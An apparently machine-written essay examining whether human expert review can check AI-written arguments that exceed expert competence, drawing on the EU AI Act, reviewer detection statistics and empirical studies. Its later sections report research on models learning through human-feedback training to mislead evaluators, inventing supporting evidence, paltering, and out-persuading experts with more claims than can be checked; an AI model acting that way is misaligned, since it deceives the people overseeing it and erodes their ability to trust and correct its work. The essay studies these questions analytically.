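# Whether human expert review can remain a check on AI arguments that exceed expert competence

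## Expert review and what it means for an argument to exceed it

In expert review, a qualified person examines an argument and decides whether to accept it, before or after others act on it. The argument may be a mathematical proof, the case for a diagnosis, or a report concluding that a piece of software is safe. Expert review assumes that the reviewer can tell a sound argument from one that is persuasive but wrong. This assumption is most plausible when the writer and reviewer have similar training. AI systems now write proofs, diagnoses and technical reports, some of which are too difficult, long or broad for any one reviewer to check in full.

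### Where institutions rely on it

Scholarly journals are a familiar example of expert review. An editor sends a submitted paper to a few specialists, called referees, who point out weaknesses and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, usually on their advice. This practice became common only in the middle of the twentieth century, and *Nature* adopted formal refereeing in 1967. Review in hospitals is quicker. Software marks a suspicious patch on a scan or proposes a diagnosis, and before treatment begins a doctor either signs off on the result or overrides it, replacing the software's answer with their own. AI developers argue that a new model is safe to release, and outside assessors examine the tests and reasoning behind that claim.

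The European Union's AI Act requires a form of expert review. Under Article 14, people must be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law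 allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

The duty does not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by older safety law, such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

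Article 14 requires that a person have the power to reject an output, but it sets no figure for how often that person must catch a wrong one. Whether the person can recognize wrong outputs depends on how people judge arguments.

### Following the steps and reading the signs

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and his answer relied on a distinction between two ways of gaining reason to believe an argument's conclusion. In the direct way, the hearer has good grounds for the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, the hearer can do neither, and instead infers from the expert's performance that the expert probably knows the subject and that the conclusion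 is therefore probably true.

If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a layperson who cannot judge any of the answers may still take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman's other signs are the agreement of further experts, credentials, having no stake in the outcome, and track record, which Goldman thought might be the best of them. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

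Direct assessment means judging an argument by following its steps, and indirect assessment means judging it by signs such as credentials, fluency, track record or agreement. Goldman wrote about novices, but the distinction also applies to specialists. On his account, a statement is beyond someone's reach only relative to that person's position, so a specialist who cannot verify a step is in roughly the same position as a novice for that step. The specialist still knows the surrounding field and so has better signs to judge by. But a referee reviewing a single AI-written proof usually has no rival expert to compare it with.

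Experiments show that mathematicians judge arguments by their source as well as their content, though their discipline prizes direct assessment above all others. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, asked 190 research mathematicians to rate from 0 to 100 how far three short arguments persuaded them. Some readers, chosen at random, were told who had written each argument. Knowing that a picture-based argument came from the eminent analyst J. E. Littlewood raised the mathematicians' average rating by 17 points. Knowing that an informal argument about the digits of pi came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, raised ratings by about 8 points among mathematicians and students together, and the effect held for the mathematicians alone. Naming the source of a textbook proof by induction did not raise its ratings.

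Two further experiments, with 71 and 214 mathematicians, found the same pattern. In the smaller one, even George Pólya's name did not make a harder formal proof more persuasive. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that an author's name influences mathematicians only when they still have doubts after reading the argument. Their formal proofs were short enough to leave little doubt, and they acknowledged that the result might differ for a proof on the scale of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. They could not test that, but they cite a mathematician who gave two indirect reasons for being sure that Perelman's proof was right: Perelman's earlier work had been reliable, and colleagues would have found any mistake.

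*Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* describes 17 interviews with research mathematicians about how they read proofs. The three general strategies it lists are reading line by line, reading in blocks, and relying on colleagues who had already read the proof. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced by authority or by examples, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read.

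Relying on these signs is reasonable when they are good, but experts learned them from human authors. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, lists what mathematicians notice in an unfamiliar paper: the quality of the exposition, whether the author applies techniques in standard ways and takes care over awkward special cases, and whether the claims fit what others have proved. Kontorovich argues that these signs cannot separate good papers from bad ones when all of them come from one AI system. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that human authors leave traces where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and that readers slow down there. Polished AI prose can remove this "natural friction" and present the hard step as smoothly as the routine one. Both mathematicians are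 drawing on their experience and give no measurements. Some of Kontorovich's signs are also partly direct evidence about the argument, since a reader has to read the special cases to see whether the author has handled them.

### Too hard, too long, too broad

An argument can be so hard that a reviewer with enough time and the right field cannot tell whether a given step holds. Tao describes a public database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, to which people have submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to verify them. Many of the proofs are probably correct, but a substantial number have not yet had an expert volunteer to vouch for them. The writing can also make proofs harder to review. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints that AI proofs dwell on trivial details and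 are "not written for humans".

An argument can also exceed expert review because it is too long or arrives with too many others. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are right. Even if every paper were readable, a mathematician looking for the flawed one would have to spend all day, every day, mostly confirming correct work, and might still miss a subtle error. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) distinguishes this problem of unread proofs from the previous one of unreadable proofs. Gamburd counts among the unread a 166-page AI proof about fluid flow, which no one had publicly reported reading in full shortly after its release.

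An argument can also be too broad for any one expert to review. For example, a developer might argue that a new model could not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The argument might include statistics about test scores, a claim about how well the model is protected from theft, and a judgement about which laboratory steps are hard. A statistician, a security engineer and a virologist might each approve their own part and still miss a flaw, if the statistician assumed that the test questions resembled what an attacker would ask and the virologist assumed that the statistician had checked.

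More time helps with length and does much less for difficulty. Extra colleagues help with breadth, provided that somebody also checks the joins.

### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed arguments from sound ones. The detection rate is the share of flawed arguments, or of the errors in them, that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the reviewer rejects. The invented figures below show one reviewer's verdicts on 100 arguments, 20 of them flawed.

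| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound arguments | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Review helped somewhat, since flawed arguments were a fifth of those reviewed but only a tenth of those accepted. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

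The value of a rejection also depends on how common flaws are. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, judged Kontorovich's papers, where one in every hundred is flawed, the reviewer would reject about sixteen sound papers for each flawed paper caught.

A reviewer can recognise that an argument is wrong without finding its flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming, because checking AI-written solutions is often hard "even for domain experts". They score separately whether a checker recognises that a solution is wrong and whether the checker names the actual error. Their programming material includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentify what is wrong with it. A reviewer who is right for the wrong reason may have been lucky, so the correct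 verdict is weak evidence that they will judge the next case correctly.

Measuring either rate also requires knowing which arguments are flawed, and even that can be uncertain. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did.

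Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If the reviewer in the table felt 95% sure of every verdict and got 84 out of 100 right, they would be overconfident by 11 points. Calibration matters most when an argument exceeds the reviewer's competence, because a reviewer who recognizes this can decline to judge and refer the argument to someone else.

The competence margin is the gap between what an expert can reliably check and what an argument demands, and it is negative when the argument demands more. It has no natural unit. As the margin goes negative, one would expect the detection rate to fall towards the false alarm rate, and once the two are equal, the reviewer's verdict gives no information about the argument. The same person may have a comfortable margin on a four-page lemma in their own specialty and a negative one on a hundred pages from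 a neighbouring field, to be reviewed on a short deadline. The margin can shrink without the expert losing any knowledge. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a parallel point about authority: expertise is an absolute threshold, while authority depends on who is better placed to know. An expert can therefore meet a superior authority and remain an expert.

### How capable the systems are, and four responses

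AI systems already produce arguments at this level. In First Proof, a 2026 test that Tao describes, mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems. Seven problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a general-purpose system settled a prominent open problem with a result that Gowers judged fit for the strongest journals. In medicine, the best systems now diagnose difficult simulated cases more accurately than physicians. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the leading model scores about 94% and experts with doctorates about 65%, according to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026. The article acknowledges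 that the comparison is not perfectly clean.

People respond to this in broadly four ways. Some hold that experts suffice, because checking an argument is usually easier than finding it and a trained community catches what one reader misses. Others hold that experts fail where they are most needed, and the World Economic Forum article adds that better AI makes this worse by taking over the practice that keeps reviewers competent. A more radical view is that people should defer to whichever party has the better track record, even when that is the AI under review. Others, including Tao, would keep the experts and add supporting structure, such as automatic filters that screen out weak submissions before they reach human referees.

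## The case for relying on experts

People who would leave the final check with experts point out that a reviewer can judge an argument without being able to write it. They add that an expert can reject whatever remains unclear, knows things that nobody told the system, works alongside other readers, and signs their own name to the decision.

### Checking and finding

Factoring 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 24 attempts, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes together, where finding the factors from the product is practically impossible but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The checker doesn't need to know how the factors were found or trust whoever found them.

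In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. The essay defends OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do safety research while people concentrate on evaluating it. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Spectators can likewise tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Separate committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* makes the same claim about academic research in general.

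The NeurIPS agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees with a shared blind spot would accept the same flawed papers. The computer scientists' belief concerns only problems that have quick checks, so it is not evidence of how many real arguments have them. Leike grants that the examples only suggest that the principle holds for safety research, and names exceptions. Writing a signature, for example, is easier than judging whether one is genuine. Rewriting code could also be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it if reviewers are afraid to run it because it may be malicious.

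Multiplying the proposed factors of a number tests the whole claim in one short step. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) calls this kind of test a bounded check and argues that overseeing AI takes less effort than doing the work only where such a check exists. Research-level arguments usually have none, and verifying them takes full competence. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) similarly argues that people can run a program, repeat a calculation, or have a small piece of software check a formal theorem, but that open-ended theory still takes a great deal of checking.

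Readers often cannot check empirical claims quickly. A reader can redo the arithmetic in a drug trial but cannot tell from the report whether the patients took the drug. A forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives, and even then a single outcome is consistent with both a 60% forecast and a 90% one. One counterexample refutes a claim that something will never happen, such as the claim that no user can make a model reveal a dangerous recipe, but confirming such a claim is hard.

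If the difficulty of a proof lies in one lemma, a reader can concentrate there. But if it is spread over 200 lines, a reader who judges each line correctly 99% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, has only a 13% chance of judging every line correctly.

Even a mechanical check leaves work for an expert. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes an author's claim, the artefact a computer runs, and the verdict the computer returns. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is correct for the artefact. An expert must still confirm that the artefact tests the claim, which is usually less work than checking the whole argument.

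The principle also compares finding and checking by workers of similar ability. Leike claims only that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart" systems. Once a machine does the finding, the comparison is between its time and effort and the expert's. Twelve hours of review is short compared with 1,000 hours of writing but long compared with an hour of computing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the step that takes the most effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) explains that better AI may not help, because an improvement in writing lets one person produce many more plausible papers while checkers must still review them one at a time. Experts may therefore fall behind even if each paper is easier to check than to write.

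### Refusing what one cannot follow

An expert who cannot follow an argument can still reject it. Leike argues that people should discard any AI research they cannot rigorously evaluate, and that the burden of proof lies on showing that a new system is safe enough. Under such a rule, an argument that exceeds the expert's competence is refused rather than mistakenly approved. Refusing can also take less knowledge than approving. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot judge a whole case but can say that one of the proposed answers is wrong. A refusal also gives the argument's author a reason to explain it more clearly or to supply a proof that a computer can check.

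When the argument is right, the refusal is a false alarm. Designers of automatic proof checkers limit this cost explicitly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* sets the goal as follows, where τ is a small tolerance:

maximise Pr(reject | flawed), subject to Pr(reject | sound) ≤ τ

The detection rate is the probability of rejecting a flawed argument, and the false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a sound one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that aims to detect errors while limiting false alarms by proposing possible errors in one step and validating them in another. An expert who rejects every argument they cannot follow seeks a high detection rate without limiting the false alarm rate.

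Suppose that 30 arguments lie beyond a reviewer and 6 of them are flawed. Refusing all 30 stops the 6 and loses 24 sound ones. In general, if a share *p* of such arguments is flawed, refusal pays only when

*p* × (cost of acting on a flawed argument) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of forgoing a sound one)

If one in five arguments is flawed, refusing to act on any of them is justified only if acting on a flawed argument does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If one in a hundred is flawed, it must do more than 99 times as much harm. Refusal therefore becomes harder to justify as AI systems improve. A mathematician can leave a doubtful proof alone for a year, but a patient whose doctor rejects a correct diagnosis may not have that long.

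The rule also assumes that people do refuse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers and gave them 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants saw an AI model's answers and researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. The participants were not experts in these subjects, so the result applies to specialists mainly when an argument exceeds their competence, which is when the rule has to work.

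### What the expert knows and the system does not

An argument can follow from the written information and still be wrong about the case, and an expert can notice this without being the better reasoner. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking the tablets listed in the record. A referee may know that specialists in a subfield use a common word in an unusually narrow sense, or that they no longer trust a published lemma.

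*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) makes a broader case for keeping people involved as AI improves. People may still have knowledge and skills that the systems lack, and an attacker who exploits an AI reviewer's weaknesses may not fool a person with different ones. Human values change, and only people can settle what people want. Future systems might also sabotage the checking, whereas institutions have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy humans. The argument about values applies when a doctor weighs side effects with a patient, but not when a referee judges whether a proof is valid.

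Researchers tested whether people and AI could be more accurate together than either alone, which they call complementarity. Human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by AI were accurate. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had gathered.

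Showing raters the AI's reasoning as well as its verdict made them less accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong. A reviewer who puts the burden of explanation on the author may therefore do better to ask for sources than for a fuller explanation. However, quotations no longer helped when more practised raters repeated the task.

The raters were crowd workers who judged the same sentences as the AI and had access to the same web. The experiment shows that people and AI make different mistakes, but it does not test private knowledge.

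The gain has also proved hard to reproduce on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined human and AI answers in a similar way on questions ranging from graduate science to spotting deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were. These participants were also lay people, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might do better.

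Private knowledge removes part of this difficulty, because a doctor who knows about the tablets can act without waiting for the software to indicate uncertainty. But the doctor could also give the software that information. If the software then reaches the right answer as often as the doctor does, the hospital still needs the doctor as a source of facts, but it needs another reason to rely on the doctor's judgment.

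### Other readers and a signature

A published argument usually has more than one reader. If ten readers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice it, though correction sometimes takes years. Leike gives another reason to trust communities. If research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved a hard problem could never convince anyone else, and every group would have to solve it again. However, a community can also be convinced too easily, which Leike's argument does not rule out.

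The 97% figure requires ten readers who make different mistakes. If all ten rely on the same reassuring signs, they tend to miss the same flaws, and the tenth reader adds little. Many papers never get ten careful readers. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) warns of a growing "verification debt" of claims that nobody has resolved. It proposes recording what researchers check in their ordinary reading and steering scarce effort towards uncertain, important and neglected claims.

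A doctor who signs off a diagnosis has reason to check it carefully, because they may have to defend it to the patient's family or a court. This argument is stronger for hospitals than for journals, whose referees are often anonymous. More effort also helps little with a step that the expert could not judge given any amount of time. Blame can distort judgement too, since experts will refuse too much if they are blamed only for bad approvals, and will approve whatever the software proposes if they are blamed only for contradicting it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* offers a reason for keeping a named person that does not depend on their catching more errors. It argues that people and institutions must take responsibility for what enters the scientific record, even if AI becomes the much stronger verifier.

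### Experts and models on the same flawed solutions

FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues' collection of correct and flawed solutions, allows a comparison of experts and AI models as checkers. The table shows the experts' scores beside those of the best model on each measure. The verdict score is F1, which combines the share of sound material that a checker accepts with the share of accepted material that is sound, and has a maximum of 1. The other score is the percentage of flaws that the checker correctly identified.

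| Material | Verdict: experts | Verdict: best model | Flaw named: experts | Flaw named: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about code | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |
| US law | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59% | 82% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

When the collection first appeared in March 2025, experts outperformed AI models on some tasks. On Lojban, they clearly beat every model then available, but OpenAI's o3, released that April, matched them. The experts' small leads in surgery are within the margin of error. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that current models have probably overtaken experts on these tasks too.

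The comparison is somewhat unfair to both experts and models. A single clinician provided the expert score on the hard medical questions, and a panel might have done better. Experts also wrote the answer key, so a model that found a flaw they had all missed would lose marks. Still, the results rule out one argument for relying on experts, that people remain the better checkers simply because checking an answer is easier than finding one, since checking is easier for models too.

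### What would refute the view

The most direct test would be to give specialists AI-written arguments from their own fields, some of them flawed, and as much time as they wanted to check them. If their detection rate fell towards their false alarm rate as the systems improved, checking would no longer be the easier task for them. The argument from private knowledge would fail if software given the doctor's extra facts made better decisions alone than the doctor made with its help. The appeal to the community would be much weaker if large groups of reviewers kept missing the same flaws that two reviewers missed. Accountability would matter less if reviewers who signed their verdicts caught no more errors than reviewers who did not.

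Evidence that experts routinely approve arguments they cannot follow would most weaken the case for relying on them. When an argument is too hard to check, experts are meant to protect people by refusing to approve it, and the other safeguards are weakest in those cases.

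## The case against relying on experts

An expert can refuse an argument for being too hard only after noticing that it is. Critics of expert review doubt that experts will reliably notice, and they expect the problem to grow as AI improves. They argue that more arguments will exceed reviewers' competence and that good writing will stop being a sign of good work. They also argue that training AI on reviewers' approval favours the errors reviewers miss, and that AI makes claims faster than anyone can check them.

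### What gets past a weaker reviewer

Let *e* be the share of submitted arguments that are flawed, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The reviewer accepts a fraction 1 − *d* of the flawed arguments and 1 − *f* of the sound ones, so the flawed share of accepted arguments is

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arguments are flawed and the reviewer wrongly rejects one sound argument in ten, accepting the other 810. If the reviewer catches 70% of the flawed arguments, 30 get through, and about 3.6% of the accepted arguments are flawed. If harder arguments reduce the detection rate to 20%, 80 get through and the figure rises to about 9%. That is only slightly below the original 10%, and the reviewer has rejected 90 sound arguments to stop 20 flawed ones.

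| Detection rate | Flawed among accepted, if 10% are flawed | Flawed among accepted, if 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 44% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The 44% row comes from a real experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience rated teaching videos, then judged an AI system's ratings of the same videos. The researchers had falsified some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video and warned the raters to verify the scores, not copy them. The raters caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. These errors were within the raters' competence, so their detection rate on harder material would probably be lower.

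Specialists' accuracy can be close to chance even in their own field. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), 25 machine learning researchers examined 64 sets of training data and predicted what behaviour each would produce in a model. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and AI systems did better than the researchers. The researchers' accuracy was closer to chance when the side effects were more surprising. But they mostly described their answers as educated guesses, so experts like these might at least know when to withhold judgement.

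A more reliable AI system can make up for poor review. The table's last column shows that a smaller share of accepted arguments are flawed when a poor reviewer checks a very reliable system than when a good reviewer checks a less reliable one. But the reliability then comes from the system, and the reviewer can no longer tell whether it has changed. A reviewer rejects a share *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* of submissions, where *e* is the share that are flawed, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the detection rate is 70%, and flawed arguments rise from 10% to 30% of submissions, rejections rise from 16% to 28%, which someone would notice. If the detection rate has fallen to 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, rejections stay at 10% whatever share of the arguments is flawed.

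*No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* offers another reply. It accepts that checking gets harder and more expensive as AI takes over the easy problems and human understanding of a field declines, and concludes that genuine expertise will become more valuable. That is plausible as a claim about the market for experts, but a scarce, highly paid expert can still miss most errors.

### When good writing was expensive

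As the margin shrinks, experts depend more on indirect signs of quality, and AI has weakened one of the most familiar signs, clear and professional prose. Such prose was some evidence of competence because it was hard to write without understanding the subject. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones read well. A reader who knows only that a paper reads well can be 80% confident that it is sound. If AI makes 95% of both kinds read well, that confidence falls to 50%, the same as for a paper the reader hasn't seen.

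Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, argues that solving a famous mathematics problem used to be good evidence of skill, because it usually took new ideas and outsiders could recognise the achievement even if they could not follow the solution. AI can now solve many such problems, perhaps without producing ideas that people can use. Goedecke compares this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people target it, but is unsure whether AI will keep solving problems without new ideas.

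The best evidence about prose comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The study measured how complex the writing was by sentence length and syllables per word, and used software to estimate which abstracts AI had helped to write. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were written with it. Referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 showed the same reversal.

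This finding supports the argument about signs but not the claim that polished prose misleads experts. Kusumegi and colleagues measured a paper's merit by referees' decisions, and referees scored the complex AI-assisted papers lower. They would have scored them higher if they had mistaken complex prose for quality. The data end in June 2024, the software could miss AI text that authors had heavily edited, and the study cannot show that AI use caused the reversal.

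Experts can stop treating fluent writing as a sign of quality now that it no longer works as one. They then need another sign, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that experienced readers sometimes pick up signals that AI-detection software misses. A reviewer who can follow every step of an argument does not need such signs, so easily produced fluency does the most damage when the argument already exceeds the reviewer's competence.

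Wording can also make an argument's steps harder to follow. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), Chen, Greschner and colleagues used AI to add emotional language to short fallacious arguments while keeping their logic intact. Readers became 14.5% worse at naming the type of fallacy and 5.5% worse at saying whether there was one. The difference suggests that the emotional tone hid the type of flaw more often than it hid that there was one. The arguments were everyday ones from teaching materials, so the experiment did not test specialists in their own fields.

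### Errors that survive approval

Suppose that an AI system writes 100 flawed arguments. Seventy have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 30 have subtle flaws, which they catch 20% of the time. The reviewers catch 69 of the arguments and approve the other 31, of which 7 have obvious flaws and 24 have subtle ones. If the next version of the system learns from the approved arguments and makes obvious and subtle mistakes in the same proportions as they do, the same reviewers will catch only 36% of its flawed arguments. In the version after that, they will catch 22%. The detection rate falls even though the reviewers are just as skilled as before and the system does not aim to mislead them.

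Developers train AI systems on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's ability to check a model's work. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that the freelancers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and its faulty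 programs passed the simple tests that a student would think to run.

Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training software had cut passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) down to 482, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The second model, which scored its answers, did not see the passage. In their fuller account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they repaired one of the three experiments by supplying the whole passage, switching to a newer model and letting it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose together with the predicted ratings, but they did not repeat the study with human checkers. When they put the cuts back into the repaired version, accuracy fell but the original pattern did not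 return, so the cuts alone may not explain that pattern.

Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real reviewers have no time to check long sources. Their experiment therefore resembles expert review of arguments beyond the experts' competence in one respect, since the reviewer cannot check the argument in either case. It differs in that their model could not see the evidence either, whereas an AI system that exceeds its reviewers' competence may have the right answer.

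*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in different tasks. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating. On one benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. When a judge can check an answer, being right is the easiest way to win approval. Selection also removes errors, as in the invented example, where it reduced 100 flawed arguments to 31. The danger is greatest when the judge cannot check, because an answer that only looks right then wins as much approval as one that is right.

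*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy in which developers describe to the model, during training, whoever is judging it, including the judge's weaknesses, so that it learns to link its bad habits to that judge. When the model is in use, they describe an ideal judge instead. However, developers can only describe the weaknesses they know about, and reviewers' unknown blind spots matter most here.

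### More claims than anyone can check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems and humans tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters on a 100-point scale. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

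The AI's lead over the coached debaters in changing opinions fell to zero when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

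At the median conversation length of 14 minutes, 37 claims leave about 23 seconds to check each one. A specialist might be able to refute any single claim but not have time to check them all. But the experts in this study were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants, not specialists. A referee reading a manuscript also sets their own pace, and an institution can limit length, as the researchers did. Knowledge may help too, since the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points months later, but a doctor or editor has usually acted by then.

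*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether advisers are more persuasive when they argue for true answers. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In one experiment, an AI adviser persuaded people 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The gap between true and false answers was about half as wide for the AI as for humans, but that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, an older model was as persuasive with false answers as with true ones.

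The human advisers had difficulty partly because they sometimes argued against their own view. They persuaded people of a false answer 43% of the time when they had believed it and 26% of the time when they had rejected it. A human author's doubts may therefore have helped readers in a way that AI-written text does not.

The participants were psychology undergraduates and online recruits, not specialists, and they had at most five minutes per discussion. Those more confident in their first answers were harder to persuade. Feedback helped most. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row talked only 21% of them out of an answer they were sure of, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% for the adviser that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right. Many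 experts work in conditions closer to those without feedback, since a referee may wait years to learn that a paper was wrong. Trials in which software gives doctors a confident wrong answer test specialists more directly.

### Does the system have to be deceptive?

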